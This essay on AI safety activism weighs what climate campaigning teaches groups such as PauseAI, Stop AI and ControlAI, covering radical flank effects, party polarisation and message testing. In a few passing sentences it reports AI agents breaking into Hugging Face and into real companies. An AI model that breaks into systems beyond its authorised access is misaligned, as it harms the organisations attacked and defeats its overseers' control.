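Bill Moyer, an American activist who worked on Martin Luther King's campaign for fair housing in Chicago, argued that a successful social movement needs people in four roles. Citizens show that the movement shares the values of ordinary people. Rebels use protest and civil disobedience to force an issue into public view. Change agents educate and organise the majority, and reformers turn public support into laws through lobbying and the courts. People can perform each role badly. A rebel may come to value disruption for its own sake, while a reformer may accept too little in order to stay on good terms with officials. Moyer thought activists in different roles tend to distrust each other even though they need each other.

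Stop AI's members are rebels, while PauseAI's are closer to change agents because their main work is to recruit ordinary people and teach them to press politicians. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, by one of PauseAI's organisers, shows how basic this work can be. The organiser spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and then had a poor first meeting, in which a staff member claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. A rebel might respond by forcing that office to pay attention to AI. The organiser instead blamed a lack of support for new advocates, which a change agent can fix by helping more constituents to write.

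PauseAI's strict rules suit this role, since a politician's staff can refuse to meet people who break the law. According to PauseAI US's statement on the lockdown, its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers turn away placards with images, such as blood, that might suggest violence, and they assign someone at protests to keep the pavement clear. Holly Elmore says she expelled Stop AI's founders over the rule on obeying the law. In Moyer's terms, the split allowed rebels and change agents to work separately. But his scheme is not evidence that the rebels' work helps PauseAI, and he developed it before anyone had tested radical flank effects in experiments.

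### Would the effect be positive?

Whether a radical wing helps AI safety probably depends on whether it stays nonviolent, whether the public can tell it apart from the moderates, and how much of the public already sympathises with the cause.

The main argument for nonviolence is that AI safety depends on friends inside the companies, rather than anything in opinion research. Harrison, who generally favours protest, is wary of disruptive tactics for this reason. In the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, the moderate group gained support even though the radicals were violent, but the participants did not have to decide whether to let moderate campaigners into their offices. People who are afraid of activists are less likely to listen to the moderates among them. During the November lockdown, OpenAI told employees to take off their badges when they left the building. The federal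 prosecutor in San Francisco has said he will treat the April attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that it was meant to change policy.

Stop AI forbids violence and reported its own co-founder to the police. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, argues that nonviolent groups give frightened people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI makes the same argument, while Weiss-Blatt thinks the groups' warnings help create the danger. The April case cannot settle this disagreement. If the allegations are true, contact with two nonviolent groups did not stop Moreno-Gama, but neither group helped him.

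The bigger problem is getting the public to tell the groups apart. PauseAI and Stop AI do not work together, but their names are easy to confuse, and PauseAI US held a joint protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI in February 2024, before Stop AI existed. Elmore expects people to learn the difference as AI becomes a bigger political issue. In the Austrian experiment, moderate climate activists gained support by distancing themselves from radicals, which suggests that she is right to keep emphasising the difference. Until the public knows these groups better, more blockades by Stop AI would be risky for PauseAI, and less so for ControlAI, which holds no protests and has a less similar name.

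Wide public support for regulating AI might protect the cause of AI safety from unpopular protesters, as Jarren Nylund suggested that wide recognition of climate change protects the climate cause. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey, which Transformer cites, 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. But this support may not be specific enough, since someone who wants AI regulated because of job losses does not necessarily want a pause to prevent extinction. Kaufmyn spoke from jail about surveillance, unemployment and the war in Gaza as well as the danger that AI "may kill all of us". Opinions about AI are also newer than opinions about the climate and probably less settled, so protest could move them further in either direction.

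### How to measure it

Testing the effect of AI protests directly would be better than guessing from climate protests. Researchers could survey the public before and after a blockade, as Social Change Lab did with Just Stop Oil's M25 protests. But Stop AI's actions are probably too small for such surveys to detect an effect, since even days of disruption on the M25 raised average awareness of Just Stop Oil only slightly.

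An experiment with real news reports would work better. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about the OpenAI blockade, a lawful PauseAI march, the attack on Altman's home, or an AI story with no protest in it. Participants would rate PauseAI, ControlAI and the proposal for a pause right after reading, and again two weeks later to show whether any effect lasted. Detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would require about 800 people per story, or 3,200 in total.

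To test Leicht's argument, the researchers could also give half the readers of each story a short explanation that PauseAI and Stop AI are separate organisations. If he is right, the blockade should harm PauseAI more among readers who do not see the explanation. Detecting that difference would take about 1,600 people for each combination of story and explanation, even if the difference were as large as the effect itself. A smaller survey could ask politicians' staff and AI company employees whether they would still agree to meet PauseAI after reading about the blockade.

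## What do climate campaigning's wider successes and failures suggest for AI advocacy?

Most climate campaigning is non-disruptive work, such as negotiating laws, choosing political allies and deciding how to talk to the public. Environmental groups have a mixed record at this, and AI campaigners have paid particular attention to what went wrong in the United States.

### Organised support

In 2009 American environmentalists seemed to have an excellent chance of passing a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited total emissions, lowered the limit over time and let companies trade permits to emit. President Obama supported the idea, as had his Republican opponent, John McCain. The US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, had negotiated a detailed blueprint. The House of Representatives passed a bill that June by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate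 never voted on one. The Senate's Democratic leader gave up in July 2010 because no version could get near the 60 votes needed.

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the way the campaign divided its work. Insiders bargained over the details, while other organisations bought advertisements to build vague public support. One, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million promoting "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". The advertisements rarely explained what the bill would do for anyone, whereas opponents told families it would cost them up to $3,100 a year. The bargaining was also lopsided, because a company could win concessions inside the coalition and still belong to business associations that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no alternative to a deal, so they kept giving ground.

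Skocpol compares this with health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, required each steering committee member to commit two staff and at least $500,000 in cash and other resources. It had local groups in dozens of Democratic districts, a network the climate bill lacked. When the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, the local groups pressed nervous representatives to pass the reform.

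Two cases are limited evidence, and these two bills faced different obstacles. The Senate had passed its health bill before the Democrats lost that seat, so campaigners mainly had to keep House Democrats united. The climate bill still needed 60 senators, and some Democrats represented coal and oil states. Skocpol accepts that these obstacles made its failure unsurprising. A grassroots network might not have saved the bill, but it would have given campaigners an organized base for later efforts.

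PauseAI's leaders think AI safety has the same gap. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Fournes describe a politician who finds an expert's briefing convincing but does nothing, because no voters have asked her to act. They had in mind Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI's position at the group's conference there in February 2026 but asked for more public support. PauseAI wants to supply a constituency, meaning an organised group of voters who politicians expect will reward or punish them on an issue. On this view the letters don't have to be eloquent, because experts make the argument and the letters show how many people care.

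One politician's remark, reported in an appeal for funding, is weak evidence, but ControlAI's experience supports the same conclusion. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, the group has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, yet the country's AI bill has stalled.

Da Rui and Fournes also argue that a movement must exist before a crisis to make use of it. The climate record supports them. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, someone who has spent a career on climate change recalls that neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 led to a response in proportion to the problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the writer sees the same risk that people will be shocked, others will play the incident down,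 and the news will move on.

### Changing demands and competing causes

Leicht doubts that a mass movement could supply useful pressure. People join a movement for a particular demand and may feel betrayed when its leaders change that demand, but the right AI policy keeps changing with the technology. He points out that a movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would now be making an unworkable demand. Progress is also hard to see because nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone accepted the number of deaths as the measure of success.

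Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement needs one clear demand, and that they would replace the pause if they found something better. This half concedes the point, since people who have marched for a pause may not want to march for its replacement. The Climate Change Act suggests a better answer. It created an independent committee to advise on emissions limits, which let Parliament adopt the net zero target in 2019 without passing a new act. AI campaigners could demand a regulator that can stop dangerous projects, and let it set the technical thresholds. PauseAI's proposed treaty already includes a standing body to enforce it.

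Leicht's other worry is that more popular causes could take over the movement. Dislike of large companies, fear of unemployment and environmental concerns all attract more people than arguments about losing control of AI. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with support for laws against child sexual abuse material. He also thinks funding a movement could make existing public support less persuasive. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes public opposition to the ban impressed them because it was clearly spontaneous.

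Opposition to data centres shows how large the competing causes are. According to the entrepreneur's essay, more than 800 community groups are fighting data centres in 49 American states, and such opposition stalled over $156 billion of construction in 2025. Most of these campaigners object to the water use, noise and electricity bills. A developer could satisfy them by paying for its own power or building elsewhere, without making AI any safer.

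Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* nevertheless recommends a broad coalition. Climate campaigners treat heat waves and rising seas as one problem because greenhouse gases cause both, and more capable AI is likewise a common cause of job losses, misinformation and the danger of losing control. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because cutting emissions reduces every climate harm, while a pause on new AI systems would leave companies free to replace workers with the ones they have. Potential allies may also disagree about the technology itself, and people who think AI doesn't work have little reason to fear that it will escape human control. In the comments on the forum essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, one participant argues that much of the left regards AI as a scam.

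PauseAI tries to prevent capture with a binding charter for its national groups and a revocable licence to use its name. These rules govern what its chapters say, but people still turn up for mixed reasons, as February's marchers did. Alliances over a single bill would be safer than a merged movement, because each group would keep its own demand after the vote.

### Party politics

Skocpol wanted the next climate campaign to mobilise the centre left. Jeffrey Heninger draws almost the opposite lesson in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*. Environmental protection was a bipartisan issue in the 1980s, but it then became polarised along party lines, with supporters of opposing parties coming to hold opposing views. Heninger thinks environmentalists could have avoided this. They allied themselves with Democrats such as Al Gore and neglected Republicans who,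 as *Environmentalism's Partisanship* summarises his argument, "were still receptive at the time".

Two defeats made matters worse by giving fossil fuel companies a chance to win over Republicans. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries, and in 1997 it backed the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty whose terms the Senate had already unanimously rejected. But Heninger believes campaigners still had time to recover, because in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubt about climate change.

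He advises AI campaigners to find allies in both parties and to keep trying even after an issue starts to polarise. He also advises them to avoid losing fights over badly designed bills and to take no position on unrelated issues. He recommends local campaigns because local politics is less partisan. The data centre disputes fit that advice well, but they are also where capture is most likely.

*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* finds little evidence in Heninger's longer report that campaigners' own choices caused the partisan split, or that Republicans would have welcomed campaigners. The reviewer suggests instead that conflict was inevitable once climate policies threatened the profits of a powerful industry.

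The cap-and-trade campaign supports the reviewer. Its organisers courted McCain, recruited large companies and chose a market-based policy that some Republicans had liked, but every Republican senator deserted them. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* blames the radicalisation of the conservative movement, which environmentalists could hardly have stopped. Heninger could answer that by 2009 environmentalists were trying to repair a split they should have prevented in the early 1990s. Neither side can show what would have happened otherwise, and Heninger warns against relying too heavily on one case.

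The risk of depending on one party is easier to show. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 committed hundreds of billions of dollars to clean energy, which Second Thoughts credits to decades of work by climate organisations. The act passed with no Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits. In Britain, almost no members of Parliament opposed the Climate Change Act in 2008, and it survived several changes of prime minister. But that consensus did not last, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act.

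AI has not yet divided Americans in this way. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. When it came to handling AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

A partisan split may be starting to form. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question around the start of June and found a gap of only five points between Democrats (71%) and Republicans (66%), compared with 22 points in the later survey. Different pollsters often get different results, so this does not prove a trend, but campaigners would be wise to watch the gap.

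In an AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. They disagreed more about how much priority to give environmental harm and competition with other countries. AI safety's central concern is therefore shared across parties, but a close alliance with environmental groups could make it more partisan. Calls for a pause are easier to attack than calls for human control in general, because opponents can say a pause would let China win. PauseAI answers that a treaty would bind China too.

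*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* urges campaigners to stop giving their opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East, because each opinion alienates someone who might agree with them about AI. A commenter objected that seeking support from the right was a mistake because the right favours industry and military uses of AI. The reply named Republicans who are worried about AI, including Senator Josh Hawley. Silence on other issues has little downside and is probably wise. But if the reviewer of Heninger's work is right, it won't prevent polarisation once a serious bill threatens AI companies' profits.

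### Which messages move people?

Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast takes no effort, and few people treat AI as a priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) cites surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The paper, which the Centre for Future Generations produced with two partner organisations, also tested which messages might make people act.

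The researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. The ranking is clear but only relative, so it doesn't show whether the winning message would get anyone to write to a politician, or whether the losing one would put them off. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, which may make jobs a weak basis for a political campaign.

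Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026 came closer to measuring action. The entrepreneur's essay reports that 3,467 British adults read about randomly assigned harms from AI, and that over a quarter of them later signed a real petition for regulation. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are presumably relative to the top message, not percentages of people moved. Extinction came last in both this trial and the American test. The two studies do not really disagree about what works best, because the American test had no environmental theme.

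The essay compares PauseAI's 300 marchers in February with the more than 1,800 people who signed a petition against one data centre in a Pennsylvania town. Signing a petition is much easier than joining a march, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. The risk of extinction can also mobilise people when the right person raises it at the right time, as PauseAI UK found after Jacob Coxon's warning.

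In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion to test the tone of Facebook advertisements for local climate talks. They showed the advertisements to over 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements politely invited people to come, while others urgently told them to. The pictures also varied, showing protests, effects of climate change such as flooding, or a diverse group of people. The urgent instructions attracted more clicks than the polite invitations, especially alongside pictures of climate impacts. The effect was strongest in Birmingham and weakest in Cardiff.

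Clicking a link takes much less commitment than attending a talk or joining a movement, and nobody has shown that the same wording works for AI. But this result is compatible with the AI tests, since a campaign could speak urgently about jobs or children. The success of the flood pictures also suggests showing visible harm rather than abstract danger. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* notes that instructions worked best even though earlier focus groups had suggested otherwise, which is a reason to test how messages affect behaviour.

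That caution applies to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), in which focus groups turned a dial to record their reactions to messages. The most effective story for both conservatives and liberals began with present concerns such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with future catastrophe. If larger trials confirm this, campaigners can talk about both everyday harms and extinction. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, which the entrepreneur's essay cites, hearing about existential risk did not make people care less about immediate harms.

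A popular message can still win support for the wrong law. Parents who worry about chatbots may be content with a ban on AI companions for children, which would do nothing about loss of control. People who favour starting with everyday harms point to Britain's Online Safety Act. Public anger over the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, helped produce broad duties for online platforms, and the government has since extended the act to AI chatbots. That is encouraging, but regulating what chatbots say to users is very different from restricting which systems a company may build.

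The cap-and-trade advertisements are a warning for AI advocates. The advertisers talked about jobs because opinion research had shown that people cared more about jobs than the climate. But Skocpol complained that the bill offered ordinary families few benefits the advertisers could describe. A campaign that promotes an AI pause as protection for workers would have the same problem, unless it also demanded something for the workers whom existing AI can replace.

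### Where the comparison breaks down

Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. This should make AI easier to police, at least for now. Safety measures would also cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy supply. And the AI industry is more divided than fossil fuel companies were, since many AI researchers admit the danger. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes the political funds backed by allies of OpenAI.

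It would be much harder to win support for a pause than for safety rules, because AI companies promise enormous benefits. *Notes from the other existential risk* remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Fossil fuels did make modern prosperity possible, but climate campaigners can offer other sources of energy, some of which are now cheaper. Advocates of a pause have no substitute for the systems they want to stop, and safe AI will probably never be more profitable than unsafe AI, according to Second Thoughts.

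The number of developers may not stay small either. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes GovAI researchers who argue that controlling development becomes less feasible as more organisations learn to build advanced AI, and that societies should also prepare to live with it. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender, which left vulnerable places poorly protected. For AI, stronger computer security could limit the damage from hacking, though adaptation would not help if AI caused human extinction.

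AI is also changing faster than the climate. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, 36 years after the first World Climate Conference. By 2026, AI agents were breaking into real companies. Three years earlier, Second Thoughts had advised AI campaigners to be patient like climate campaigners, because the disruption of the next few years would resemble problems society already knew how to handle. Campaigners may have to ask for restrictions without waiting for the kind of consensus that climate scientists had decades to build.

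Partial success may also be worth less to AI safety advocates than to climate campaigners. Each tenth of a degree of warming avoided prevents some harm, so a weak climate law is usually better than none. Partial limits on AI's harm to jobs or its use in fraud would help in the same way. Loss of control is different because AI may reach a level of capability beyond which people could not regain control, and nobody knows where that level is. In that case, slowing AI down would help only if researchers used the extra time to make AI safe, or governments used it to agree on a lasting halt.

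Some partial measures could increase the danger. A pause in one country might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Leicht gives the example of companies that stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally. Campaigners might see this as a victory even if it increased the danger.
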